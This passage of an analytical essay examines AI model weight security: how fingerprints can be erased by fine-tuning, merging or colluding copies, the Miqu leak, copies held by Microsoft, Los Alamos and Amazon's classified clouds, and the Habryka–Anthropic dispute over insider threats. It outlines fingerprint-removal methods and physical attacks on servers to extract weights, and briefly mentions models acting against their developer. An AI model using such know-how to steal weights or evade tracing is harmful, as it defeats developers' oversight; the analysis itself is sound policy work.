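If k = 3, a developer that tests 100 pairs should expect about 33 matches by luck. If it finds 60, the excess is 26.7, and the formula puts the chance of getting that many by luck at no more than one in 1.5 million. With 12 matches in 20 pairs, the share is still 60%, but the limit rises to about 6%. This is one reason to embed many pairs, especially if the thief may have damaged some of them.

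Accusing a customer requires a stricter test than recognising a model, because the developer compares the leaked copy with every recipient's fingerprint. With 1,000 recipients who each have their own 100 pairs, the chance that any innocent recipient reaches 60 matches is at most 1,000 times one in 1.5 million, or about 0.07%. The 20-pair test could implicate dozens of innocent customers.

The formula accounts only for coincidental matches. Like the download link in the LLaMA torrent, a perfect match shows whose copy leaked but not who leaked it. A customer could also point out that the developer can produce a copy with anyone's fingerprint and may have leaked that copy from its own systems.

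### What weakens a fingerprint

Quantisation can accidentally damage a fingerprint, because the mark consists of small changes to the weights that rounding may remove. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) warns of this, though its own marks survived. Liu and colleagues could still read every code after GPTQ reduced the attention weights to three bits. At two bits, watching the router recovered less than a fifth of the symbols, but comparing the weights still recovered all of them.

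Miqu may be a real example of a mark surviving quantisation, depending on who quantised it. Mistral may have sent the customer files that were already quantised, or the employee may have quantised them before uploading them. Mensch's statement is consistent with either.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, affects some fingerprinting methods far more than others. *DNF* (2026) reports that two extra rounds of training erased one older kind of fingerprint completely and left another intact. Nasery and colleagues inserted 1,024 pairs, fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, and found that 77% of the pairs still worked. Liu and colleagues could still read at least 98% of the symbols after fine-tuning, but they trained for only 300 steps with two examples each, and a thief could do much more than that in a weekend on a rented chip.

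A thief can also merge the stolen model with a similar one by averaging their weights. When Nasery and colleagues mixed a marked model in equal parts with an unmarked relative, 61% of the pairs survived. When the marked model made up a fifth of the mixture, about 10% survived. Under the formula above, luck alone could produce more than that, so the developer could no longer prove anything with those pairs. With that mixture, though, the thief would also have kept rather little of the stolen model.

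Collusion is a harder problem, and giving each recipient a separate mark does not solve it. Two recipients can compare their copies to see where they differ, and much of the difference will be the marks. In *BlackCATT* (2026), averaging two copies disrupted the marks more than the other changes tested, while the model stayed accurate.

The usual remedy is to let the marks overlap. Nasery and colleagues put each pair in a random selection of the copies, about 24% of them in one experiment. If three recipients collude, their copies will share about 1.4% of the pairs (0.243 cubed), or roughly 29 out of 2,048. Comparing the copies does not reveal these pairs, because all three copies agree on them. The developer then counts how many of the pairs in each recipient's copy the suspect model answers correctly, and the recipient with the highest count should be one of the colluders. With 2,048 copies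 and more than 2,048 pairs, the researchers almost always caught at least one of the three.

Liu and colleagues' codes overlap in a similar way. With 1,000 recipients, the researchers could name everyone in a group of up to eight who had averaged their copies. With 10,000, the limit fell to five because more groups could have produced the same average. When they shortened the code from 16 positions to eight, they could not reliably trace even two colluders among 10,000 recipients.

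These tests mostly cover known forms of damage, and a determined opponent may do better. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tested ten published methods against someone who runs a stolen model behind an interface and tries to hide its fingerprint. Eight failed completely, including the key-and-response method described above. That result matters less for a leak like Miqu, where the developer can download the files and examine the weights directly.

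### Preventing, identifying and deterring leaks

A fingerprint does not prevent anyone from copying the weights. Miqu ran as well for strangers as it had for the customer, and Mistral's mark did not slow the downloads. A developer arguing that its weights are secure therefore can't offer a fingerprint as direct evidence that outsiders will not obtain the model.

Miqu is better evidence that a developer can identify the source of a leak, though it is unclear whether the watermark identified this one. Mensch said within three days that the leaker worked for an early-access customer. He mentioned the watermark in the same sentence but did not say that it had led him to the leaker. Perhaps only one customer had that version of the model, or the employee confessed, or the customer noticed the leak first and called. Even a separate fingerprint for each customer would normally identify only the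 company, so finding the employee probably required the customer's access records or an admission.

The remaining way a fingerprint could help the argument is by deterring leaks. Recipients who expect the developer to trace a leak may be less likely to leak, and even a modest reduction in that risk is valuable when there are many recipients. The mark evidently did not deter this employee, but it is unclear whether the employee knew about it. Employees at other customers may also have considered leaking the model and decided against it, which no outsider would ever learn.

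Deterrence also depends on what happens after the developer traces a leak. A company can write penalties into its contracts, but future recipients will judge the risk of leaking partly by how it treated the last leaker. In this case, they saw only a joke about attribution. If Mistral punished the customer or the employee, it did so too quietly to deter anyone else.

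## Partners that hold their own copy: Microsoft, government networks and customers' data centres

Miqu was already an old model when a customer's employee leaked it, so Mistral could joke about it. Some partners hold newer models under multi-year agreements. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models until 2032. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, has run an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. Amazon has run a version of Anthropic's Claude on networks for classified government data. The contracts are confidential, so outsiders have to rely on the parties' announcements and, in Anthropic's case, on evidence in its lawsuit against the US government.

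### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), its rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032. Its rights to "research IP" end in 2030, or sooner if a panel of experts confirms that OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI as capable as people at most tasks. Research IP covers the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models and any models it intends only for research or internal use.

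Microsoft also lists what falls outside research IP, including model weights, model architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these, which are much the same items a thief would want.

Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's "IP for models and products" still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI may now serve its products from any cloud, though they will normally ship first on Microsoft's Azure. A weight-security argument may therefore have to cover more companies that hold the weights.

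Microsoft has physical custody of at least the models behind the OpenAI products that Azure runs, because Azure cannot run them without the weights. Microsoft's right to OpenAI's weights doesn't establish whether it holds any others. A company that only hosts a model can try to keep its staff away from the weights, but Microsoft is also licensed to use them, and a team that fine-tunes an OpenAI model for a Microsoft product presumably needs to work with its weights. That access would be hard to reconcile with RAND's ban on third-party access at SL3.

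Neither company appears to have published how many Microsoft employees can copy the weights, or whether OpenAI can inspect the access logs. Microsoft's post mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for models developed after AGI, but it doesn't give rules for storing weights or reporting a theft, or explain how OpenAI's safety framework applies to Microsoft's copy. The contract may well contain such rules.

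Microsoft has good reason to protect any OpenAI weights it holds. Its stake in OpenAI was roughly 27% in October 2025, worth about $135 billion, so a leak that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost Microsoft about $1.35 billion. But the two companies' interests aren't identical. Their October agreement lets Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and use OpenAI's IP to do so, up to a limit on computing power. Such projects could create more copies of the weights for OpenAI to track. Microsoft also failed to prevent the Storm-0558 break-in, despite having strong reasons to do so.

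### An OpenAI model at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January that it would "install" OpenAI's latest reasoning models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the project, and that researchers at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share the model. NNSA (2025), the government agency that oversees all three laboratories, reported that by 28 August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running the models. Los Alamos identified the version as o3, and OpenAI has confirmed the deployment.

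The laboratory must have had a copy of the weights, because Venado's own chips needed them to run the model. Venado was also on a classified network, so it could not send queries to OpenAI over the internet. In RAND's terms, this is an on-premises deployment, with the laboratory in physical custody.

Researchers from three laboratories could use the model, but being able to send it prompts does not necessarily let them read the weight files. Venado's administrators and whoever brought the files in, possibly including OpenAI or Microsoft staff, matter more to the risk of theft. The number of these people, the security terms and how OpenAI's safety framework treats this copy do not seem to be public. OpenAI probably sees little of what happens on the machine, unless its employees have clearances to work there or the laboratory that runs it reports back.

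### Claude Gov on Amazon's classified clouds

More is known about Anthropic's arrangement. Scientific American reported that Claude reached classified systems in late 2024 through a platform from Palantir, a data company with many military customers. Anthropic later announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for classified work. The US defence department (now also called the Department of War) has used it since March 2025.

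Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that Claude Gov runs on Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, so Amazon's machines hold the weights. Every user must have at least a Secret clearance and work inside an accredited network, and Anthropic adds that "we do not currently monitor usage". The most capable version at that time was a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to refuse fewer requests. In tests it went along with some kinds of misuse that Anthropic had not meant to permit, so a thief would need less retraining to misuse it than to misuse the commercial version.

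Anthropic's inability to see into these systems became an issue in court. The company had refused to drop contract terms that barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the government designated it a supply chain risk, arguing among other things that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, rejected that argument in August. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a deployed model, or read the department's prompts. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had also told an appeals court it had no "kill switch".

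These facts helped Anthropic in the lawsuit, but they make it harder to argue that the weights are secure. A developer that can't reach the deployed system can't look for signs of theft there. Monitoring usage would help only a little, because prompts would not reveal an administrator copying the files. To detect that, Anthropic would need access logs and records of outgoing data, which Amazon or the department would have to supply.

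The list of holders is also slightly uncertain. The court says Anthropic provides the model either to the department or to a prime contractor, while the February report lists only Amazon's clouds. Both can be right if the contractor works inside those clouds, but if it received files of its own, the argument would require another sub-claim.

Taking the weights back is a further problem. On 5 March 2026 the department told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days. Anthropic could not have checked for itself that every copy and backup was gone. The court has since ruled the government's measures unlawful. Anthropic offers Claude Gov for classified environments on Amazon's cloud, according to its product page *Claude for government*, but it is unclear whether the department still uses it.

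### What Anthropic's framework requires of the copy

Claude Gov seems to fall under the ASL-3 Security Standard, since the February report names the older Claude Sonnet 4 as the most capable model under the weaker ASL-2. The report describes ten notable controls on weights, some apparently written for Anthropic's own offices and systems. For example, only devices that Anthropic manages may log in to systems containing weights, and only approved software may run on employees' devices. Amazon's administrators in a Top Secret data centre presumably use other devices, under other rules. Anthropic has said partners must implement equivalent controls, but its appendix on weight security doesn't mention Claude Gov or explain how anyone checked that they had.

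Even if true, Anthropic's claims about ASL-3 also do not cover some of the most likely threats to Claude Gov, because the standard excludes targeted attacks by states and sophisticated insiders. Foreign intelligence services are interested in a Top Secret cloud whether or not it holds an AI model, and anyone trying to steal from it would probably want help from inside.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, provides a check before weights leave the company. A designated officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. The main text has no separate rule for what happens to a partner's copy afterwards. It requires regular risk reports on "publicly deployed" models. It is unclear whether this includes a model available only to people with clearances, though Anthropic did include Claude Gov in its February report.

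### Commercial customers' data centres

A business that buys a closed model to run in its own data centre is in much the same position as Los Alamos, usually with weaker physical security. The customer holds the weights, and its administrators can log in to the machines that store them. The developer sees only what the software reports back, which may be nothing if the customer bought the model to keep its data off outside networks. The sales contract sets the security terms. If the developer delivers ordinary files that the customer can read, it cannot claim SL3 for that model. It could instead rely on hardware meant to hide the weights from the machine's owner.

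Each sale also gives another customer a copy of the weights. The risk therefore grows with the number of customers, as it did with the number of LLaMA recipients, and the developer has a commercial reason to keep selling.

### Comparing these partners with Miqu's leaker

The large partners have more to lose than Mistral's customer did, and the government ones vet people more thoroughly.

| Holder | Known vetting | What a leak could cost |
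|---|---|---|
| Mistral's customer | Mistral selected it; no details are public | Early access to models; no penalty became public |
| Microsoft | OpenAI's partner since 2019; checks on staff with access are not public | Part of the value of its stake in OpenAI |
| Los Alamos | Staff on a classified network normally need clearances | Future access to models; possible criminal charges for the leaker |
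| Amazon's classified clouds | Users need at least a Secret clearance; Anthropic does not describe the checks on administrators | Business with Anthropic and the government; possible criminal charges for the leaker |

However, an organisation's potential losses from a leak may not be good evidence that it will prevent one. Mistral's customer presumably didn't want a leak either, but one enthusiastic employee caused it anyway. It is more useful to compare that employee with, say, an administrator on a classified network, who has been through a background investigation and might go to prison for taking files out. Those safeguards should deter anyone who only wants to share an interesting model, but they are less reassuring against a foreign intelligence service that is prepared to spend years recruiting or blackmailing one person.

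A large partner may also vet its staff better than a small customer does and still be no safer, because more people can copy the weights. Suppose five people at a small customer have that access, and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year. The total risk is about 2.5%. At a large partner with 200 such people, each would have to be about 50 times less likely to leak them for the total risk to be 2%. These probabilities are invented. A developer would need to know how many people can actually copy the weights before it could treat a large partner as safer, and none of these partners seems to have published that number.

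In the government's case, most of the known vetting was of Anthropic and its models. The defence department's security agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Cloud providers and the department also test each new Claude model before approving it for use. There is no public sign that Anthropic inspected the department or the cloud providers. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for its highest levels of cloud security below classified, but those authorisations are not evidence of how secure the Secret and Top Secret clouds are.

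### Better protection that the developer cannot verify

A classified network may still protect weights better than the developer can. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's second risk report, relays Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states with novel attacks. Governments build classified networks with those opponents in mind. Keeping the machines off the public internet also removes the easiest way to steal a very large file, so a thief would need someone to carry it out of the building.

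That protection gives only limited support to the overall claim that the weights are secure. Anthropic made Claude Gov from the commercial version of Sonnet 4.5, which it sells through ordinary clouds, so a thief who finds the Top Secret cloud too difficult can try one of those. A classified network can't reduce the risk from the other clouds, and at best it adds very little to the total.

This also means the developer only has to show that the extra copy adds little to the risk from the others, not that the government's network would defeat every spy. If the other holders together have a 3% chance of losing the weights in a year, a classified copy with a 0.1% chance raises the total to about 3.1%, and one with a 1% chance raises it to about 4%. A government accreditation report might be enough to tell those two cases apart, if the developer could read it. Anthropic's clearance could in principle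 let some of its employees read it and tell the company whether the delegated claim holds, without disclosing the details. Neither Anthropic nor the government appears to have said whether this has happened.

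## The dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic also sells Claude through the ordinary commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka (2025) argued that the company had promised to protect the weights even from these three hosts, and that it probably could not. Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where he posted this in November. Two people at Anthropic replied, and much of the dispute was about whether a cloud company's staff count as "insiders".

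### What Anthropic promised

The promise is in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Habryka was reading version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025. Under its ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope include "corporate espionage teams" and "internal employees". Elsewhere, Anthropic shortens this requirement to being highly protected against "non-state attackers".

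The standard excludes about ten non-state organisations that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks on unknown software flaws. It also excludes sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The footnote that distinguishes them from basic insiders doesn't define "insider".

Version 2.2 of the policy introduced the exception for sophisticated insiders. Before that, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic explains in the changelog that the weapons threat behind the standard involves large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards. It says a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that reliably defeats the safeguards, is more likely to cause this than theft. It adds that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal the model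 do not significantly affect the risk.

Version 2.2 also requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the standard even when they run in a partner's environment with different safeguards. It doesn't require Anthropic to publish this documentation. In its May 2025 account of the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic did publish a list of controls that partners must have: multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, role-based access, integrity verification, logical separation, insider threat protections, audit logging, penetration testing, and approval of access for model deployments. The list does not name any partner or explain how anyone checked that the controls were in place.

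### Habryka's argument

Habryka's case has four premises and a conclusion.

- Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and it made no exception for teams at the companies that host Claude.
- Weights covered by the promise are in many ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres.
- A senior executive at one of these companies could give its espionage team practically unlimited physical access to a machine that runs Claude.
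- A competent team with that access could extract the weights without much difficulty.
- Anthropic is therefore breaking its promise.

He suggested that the team might slightly alter the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a machine it controlled. The theft would put the host's business and reputation at great risk, but he thought it would be technically feasible.

Habryka objected because he thought a company should do what its policy says. He did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless, and he wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world. He had sent the company roughly the same argument one or two months before he published it, on the day Anthropic announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia. In a postscript he guessed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Google's or Amazon's, so many attackers without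 a state's abilities might now be able to get the weights. He said he was "really not confident" of this.

The postscript describes a different threat from the main argument, an outsider breaking into a host. Such an attacker is not an insider under anyone's definition, and Anthropic's own list of attack routes includes attacks on cloud providers. If Habryka's guess about Microsoft were right, the exception for insiders would not help Anthropic.

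### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied in a comment on Habryka's post. He said Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deploys models, including clouds, and has made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He could not discuss particular partnerships.

Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the hosts could extract the weights even with a senior executive's support. He agreed that, if so, Anthropic was keeping its promise. Clinton did not confirm this publicly. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly by email that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some comments off the record.

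Clinton's two answers are compatible, but they support different claims. Anthropic can apply the same controls at every host even if those controls can't stop the host's own executives. His email suggests he thought the policy didn't require the controls to stop them.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said more directly that the threat was out of scope. He doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had executive-approved teams for stealing from partners, or that their executives would agree to such a theft at current levels of AI capability. With models of this kind, he worried mainly about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough to address that threat.

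Habryka replied that nobody would naturally call a cloud company's executive an insider at Anthropic. If such executives counted as insiders, he said, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing firms, accept their promise not to use them, and still comply with its policy.

Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of sophisticated insiders more narrowly, as people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He had asked around but still did not know why the policy referred to "systems that process model weights" instead. He doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had such authorisation.

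Karnofsky's definition brings a technician who can touch a server but has no permission to access the weights back into scope, so Anthropic has to be able to stop that person. In a later comment he said his impression was that Anthropic could, though the judgement wasn't his to make and he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. He also said that an attacker could be out of scope without Anthropic treating a theft as unimportant.

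### Three meanings of "insider"

The exchange produced three readings of the exception, which leave Anthropic with quite different promises.

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | Number of people excluded | What the promise means for a host's espionage team |
|---|---|---|
| People at Anthropic with access to systems that process the weights | 50 to 100, in Habryka's estimate | Anthropic must be able to stop the team |
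| People at Anthropic or its hosts with such access | 2,000 to 3,000, in Habryka's estimate | The promise does not cover the team |
| People at any organisation with authorised access to the weights | Unpublished | Anthropic must be able to stop the team, unless authorised people carry out the theft |

The wording of version 2.2 favours the first reading. The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees", and the reason given for the exception in the changelog that Karnofsky cited is the small number of "employees" who could steal the model. The clause about third parties would also achieve less if the standard did not cover anyone at a partner who had access to the machines.

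But the wider readings have some support. The footnote defines the two kinds of insider by their access and doesn't mention who employs them. Karnofsky pointed to a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that he thought supported his usage. One commenter searched RAND's report on securing weights and found insider threats described as "e.g., company employees", which suggests that other people can be insiders too. But the commenter also found that almost every other passage on the subject mentioned only employees.

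Habryka said he had asked between 5 and 15 people, none of whom shared Karnofsky's reading. He also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, and their answers supported his reading. This is modest evidence, because he chose whom to ask and chatbots can misread a policy too. He was about 75% confident that a neutral third party would agree with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was the unusual one, but he wasn't confident either.

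Karnofsky's practical reason for treating insiders separately was that people with authorised access are hard to stop, and a company already has its own reasons to vet them and keep their number small. This is a good reason to exclude Anthropic's employees but a weaker one for excluding a host's employees, because Anthropic neither hires them nor decides how many there are.

The risk that the promise leaves out depends heavily on how many people it excludes. Suppose each excluded person has a 0.01% chance of stealing the weights in a year, independently of the others. The total chance is about 0.75% with 75 people and 22% with 2,500. For the larger group's total to be 0.75%, each person's chance would have to be about three in a million. The 0.01% figure is invented, and a technician who can reach a server may be much less able to steal from it than an engineer who works with the weights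 every day. Even so, 2,500 people is 25 times the largest number that RAND would let run arbitrary code on the weights at SL3.

### Testing the premises

Each of Habryka's premises depends partly on something that Anthropic or its hosts have not published.

| Premise | Main public evidence | Unpublished fact that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The promise covers teams at hosts | The wording of version 2.2 | How Anthropic itself defined "insider" when it wrote the policy |
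| The weights are in many ordinary data centres | The regions where each cloud offers Claude | Which sites hold the weights, and with what precautions |
| An executive could arrange physical access | The hosts run the buildings | What Anthropic may inspect, and whose approval the host requires |
| Physical access is enough to get the weights | Security specialists' general view of such attacks | What hardware runs Claude, and how it performed in any physical tests |

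The first premise has a weakness besides the meaning of "insider", since the hosts might be among the roughly ten powerful non-state organisations that the standard excludes. Habryka considered this but thought they were not, because the theft would need no state backing or new software flaws, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to limit to about ten.

But the standard excludes these organisations for what they are "capable of", whatever method they actually use. Google has a well-known team that finds unknown software flaws, and few non-state organisations have comparable resources. Anthropic's reason for the exclusion is that the model should not meaningfully increase these organisations' ability to do harm, and this fits Google too, since it already has powerful models of its own. Anthropic has not published any names, so whether Amazon and Microsoft also belong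 on the list is a matter of judgement. Excluding the hosts for their capabilities would have been a better defence than calling their executives insiders, although it makes the phrase "corporate espionage teams" cover less than most readers would expect.

The second premise is the best supported. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as available through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure, and both models require ASL-3 protections. The list shows where customers can get the models, but not necessarily whose machines hold the weights, since a cloud company can sell access to a model that runs elsewhere. But Habryka could be wrong about two of the three companies and still be right, because his argument requires only one host with a poorly protected copy.

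Less is known about what an executive could arrange. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could see the hosts' cameras or had access logs that nobody could falsify. Even with both, he said, Anthropic could not easily verify a host's claims about where its machines were. But the executive would need help from other people, any of whom might refuse or tell Anthropic. Habryka's best guess was that Anthropic considered a theft of this kind very likely to be caught.

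The chance of being caught makes a theft less likely, but it doesn't make the weights harder to extract. Habryka compared the scandal that would result from an attempt to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He thought it about 50% likely that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of extracting the weights, and about 6% likely that one of them would think an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. If an attempt had an even chance of succeeding, his 6% estimate would imply about a 3% chance of losing the weights to a host in a year.

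Both of his figures are guesses. Unlike a leak such as LLaMA's, a theft by a competitor would also leave the weights with a company that had every reason to keep them secret, so terrorists would gain little unless the weights leaked again. Karnofsky's judgement that the threat adds little to the danger ASL-3 is meant to address is therefore reasonable, even if Habryka is right about the wording.

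Habryka and another user, Dave Kasten, had discussed the last premise, that physical access is enough, earlier on the same forum. Kasten said that cloud customers routinely have to trust their hosts to some extent and use other controls to reduce the risk. Habryka had not shown that those controls were inadequate, and Kasten asked him to describe a specific attack. As Kasten understood it, the weights ran inside a locked-down environment that received the decryption keys only when needed, in a building designed to limit what insiders could do. He added that the same companies run clouds for Top Secret government work.

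Habryka answered that an executive who wanted the weights could send someone to a server to manipulate the hardware into writing them to storage unencrypted, or to read them from the connection between the memory and the processor. As far as he knew, Anthropic ran Claude in normal data centres as well as the classified ones. He offered to bet at two to one on what an independent expert would say about Anthropic's protection against such a theft.

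Neither Kasten nor Habryka could settle the matter. Kasten described an arrangement that Anthropic has not publicly confirmed. Habryka relied on the general view among people he knew in computer security and on the joint paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, which recommends protections that he said most data centres lacked. A host could have installed some of those protections for Anthropic without announcing it. Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to the machines without authorised access would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, though he too said he was not confident.

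Habryka's premise is plausible, since makers of confidential-computing hardware do not design it to withstand physical attacks. But this does not show that a team could defeat the particular machines that run Claude, and Kasten was right to ask for that evidence before accepting that Anthropic had broken its promise. When Anthropic claims that the weights are secure, however, it has to supply evidence for that claim and cannot rely on its critics' failure to demonstrate a theft.

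Anthropic says it is protected against "most" attackers' attempts, so it could admit that three unusually well-placed companies might succeed and still claim that most attackers would fail. But the policy lists corporate espionage teams as in scope without any such exception. A promise with that exception would also be little help to readers deciding whether to trust the hosts.

### What version 3 changed

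Habryka suggested that Anthropic revise the policy to state an exception for major cloud providers, use another word for the people it was excluding, or at least define "insider", in that order of preference. Karnofsky said he would argue for clarification or revision in the next version. He also said the policy's level of detail was probably a mistake, because it is hard to know in advance which measures will matter.

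Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which it calls a comprehensive rewrite, on 24 February 2026, about three months after the post. Version 3.4, in force since July, no longer contains the list of attackers in scope for ASL-3, the footnote about insiders or the clause about third-party environments. It also includes none of Habryka's three repairs. There is no public sign that the dispute caused the rewrite. Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because one company cannot keep the risk low if others do not act, and because fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid.

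In the new policy, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The policy moves most of the detail into risk reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. When a report describes a protection, Anthropic must either keep its practice consistent with the description or record noteworthy changes. This requirement would cover a description of how the weights are protected at hosts, if a report contained one.

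The policy also recommends measures for the whole industry as models become more capable, but it does not commit Anthropic to taking them alone. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends security roughly at the level of RAND's SL4. The defences should stop the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime. Companies within such a regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights".

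That sentence comes close to Habryka's problem, since Google and Microsoft both host Claude and develop their own models. It implies that a rival outside such a regime should count as a potential thief, even if it is also a host. A regime to prevent catastrophes would not necessarily stop a rival from stealing weights for commercial reasons, but it might make the theft less dangerous to everyone else.

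At the same level, the policy says that even "malicious employees and other insiders" with the greatest access should not gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. The phrase suggests that some insiders are not employees, which is closer to Karnofsky's usage. But the controls the policy then describes apply to the company's employees and contractors, including its chief executive. It doesn't mention a cloud host's staff.

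Habryka raised the matter partly to persuade people to stop relying on companies to follow their own policies. The blogger thezvi expresses a related doubt about the 2026 documents in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He expects a leading AI company to revise a risk threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. On that view, the exact scope of a security promise is a poor guide to what a company will do. A weight-security argument still needs an exact scope, because nobody can check the argument without knowing which attackers it covers.

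### The risk reports of February and August 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic published its first risk report under the new policy and restored the scope that the policy had dropped. The scope again included corporate espionage actors and excluded sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined in almost the same words as the old footnote. The definition kept the phrase "systems that process model weights", which Karnofsky had been unable to explain, and Anthropic still did not say whether a host's staff could be insiders.

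Most of the report's ten notable controls would do little against the theft that Habryka described.

| Control in the February report | Why a host's team with physical access might avoid it |
|---|---|
| Limits on data leaving sensitive environments | The team could carry a storage device out by hand |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | It would be reading the memory without asking for access |
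| Approved software only on employees' devices | It would not need an Anthropic employee's device |
| Hardware security keys | It would not need to log in as an Anthropic employee |
| Approved devices only for logging in | The same |
| Limits on where weights may be stored | The cloud's own software enforces these |
| Hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts | It would not need such an account |
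| Separation between networks | It would already be at the machine |
| Central monitoring for suspicious patterns | Anthropic would see only what its systems and the host recorded |
| Rejection of privileged operations from unapproved network locations | Reading the memory directly need not involve such an operation |

These controls are useful against other attackers. Several of them would hinder a criminal who had stolen an Anthropic employee's password, for example. The list is also only partial. Anthropic requires its partners to have insider threat protections, audit logs and access approvals, which might well stop a rogue technician. They are less convincing against an executive in charge of the people who operate them, the case on which Habryka built his argument.

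The second report, which Anthropic published in mid-August, covers the company's models and activities up to 15 July 2026. According to ai.rud.is, its appendix on weight security has essentially the same scope and lists the same ten controls. The public version withholds caveats about six of the controls without identifying them. In February, Anthropic had marked a redaction beside only one control, the rule about a second employee's approval, although it had also withheld an entire appendix for public safety reasons.

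Some of the missing text may be about hosts. The policy allows Anthropic to redact information for several reasons, including its contracts with third parties, and to protect details about organisations it works with. Readers therefore can't tell whether the reports contain little about hosts because Anthropic has little evidence or because it has removed that evidence. At least 200 employees must receive the full version, so some people inside the company should know which explanation is right.

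The August appendix contains one new remark about hosts. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says its weights are becoming harder to protect partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. This gives some support to Habryka's postscript, although Anthropic does not appear to say which providers are behind. It is also consistent with Clinton's statement that there are no exceptions, since Anthropic may set the same requirements for every host and still find that some meet them better than others.

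The appendix gives two other reasons why protection is getting harder. AI capabilities are improving faster than defences. Anthropic is also closing off other ways to exploit its models, for instance by checking customers more strictly, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

Another incident in the August report shows how people at a supplier can exceed their access. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets its holder send requests to a model. For about two weeks the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. Like the technician whom Karnofsky put back in scope, the contractors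 had some legitimate access but no permission to do what they did. The incident is weak evidence about how secure the hosts are, because a data-labelling platform is much easier to attack than a guarded server.

Outside reviewers could examine the passages the public cannot see. The policy requires Anthropic to arrange a full external review only if a report covers models that can automate AI research and redacts information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it did not request one for the August report.

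*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an outside assessment of the report's chapter on models that might act against their developer's intentions. The reviewers work at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they based what they call a relatively lightweight review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. The chapter includes a short section in which Anthropic presents weight security as one of the barriers to harmful behaviour by its own models. The review did not cover the separate appendix, which contains the scope, the ten controls and the remark about uneven providers.

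## Tests and breaches of AI clouds

In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its newer providers varied in how mature their security was, but it apparently did not say which ones were behind. SemiAnalysis, which researches chips and data centres, had just spent four months testing clouds of this kind, and it published its findings at the end of that month. In the autumn, attackers broke into several companies that run AI models for others. Much of this evidence concerns tenant isolation, which stops one cloud customer from reaching another's data or machines. The rest concerns cloud companies' own suppliers.

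### SemiAnalysis's tests

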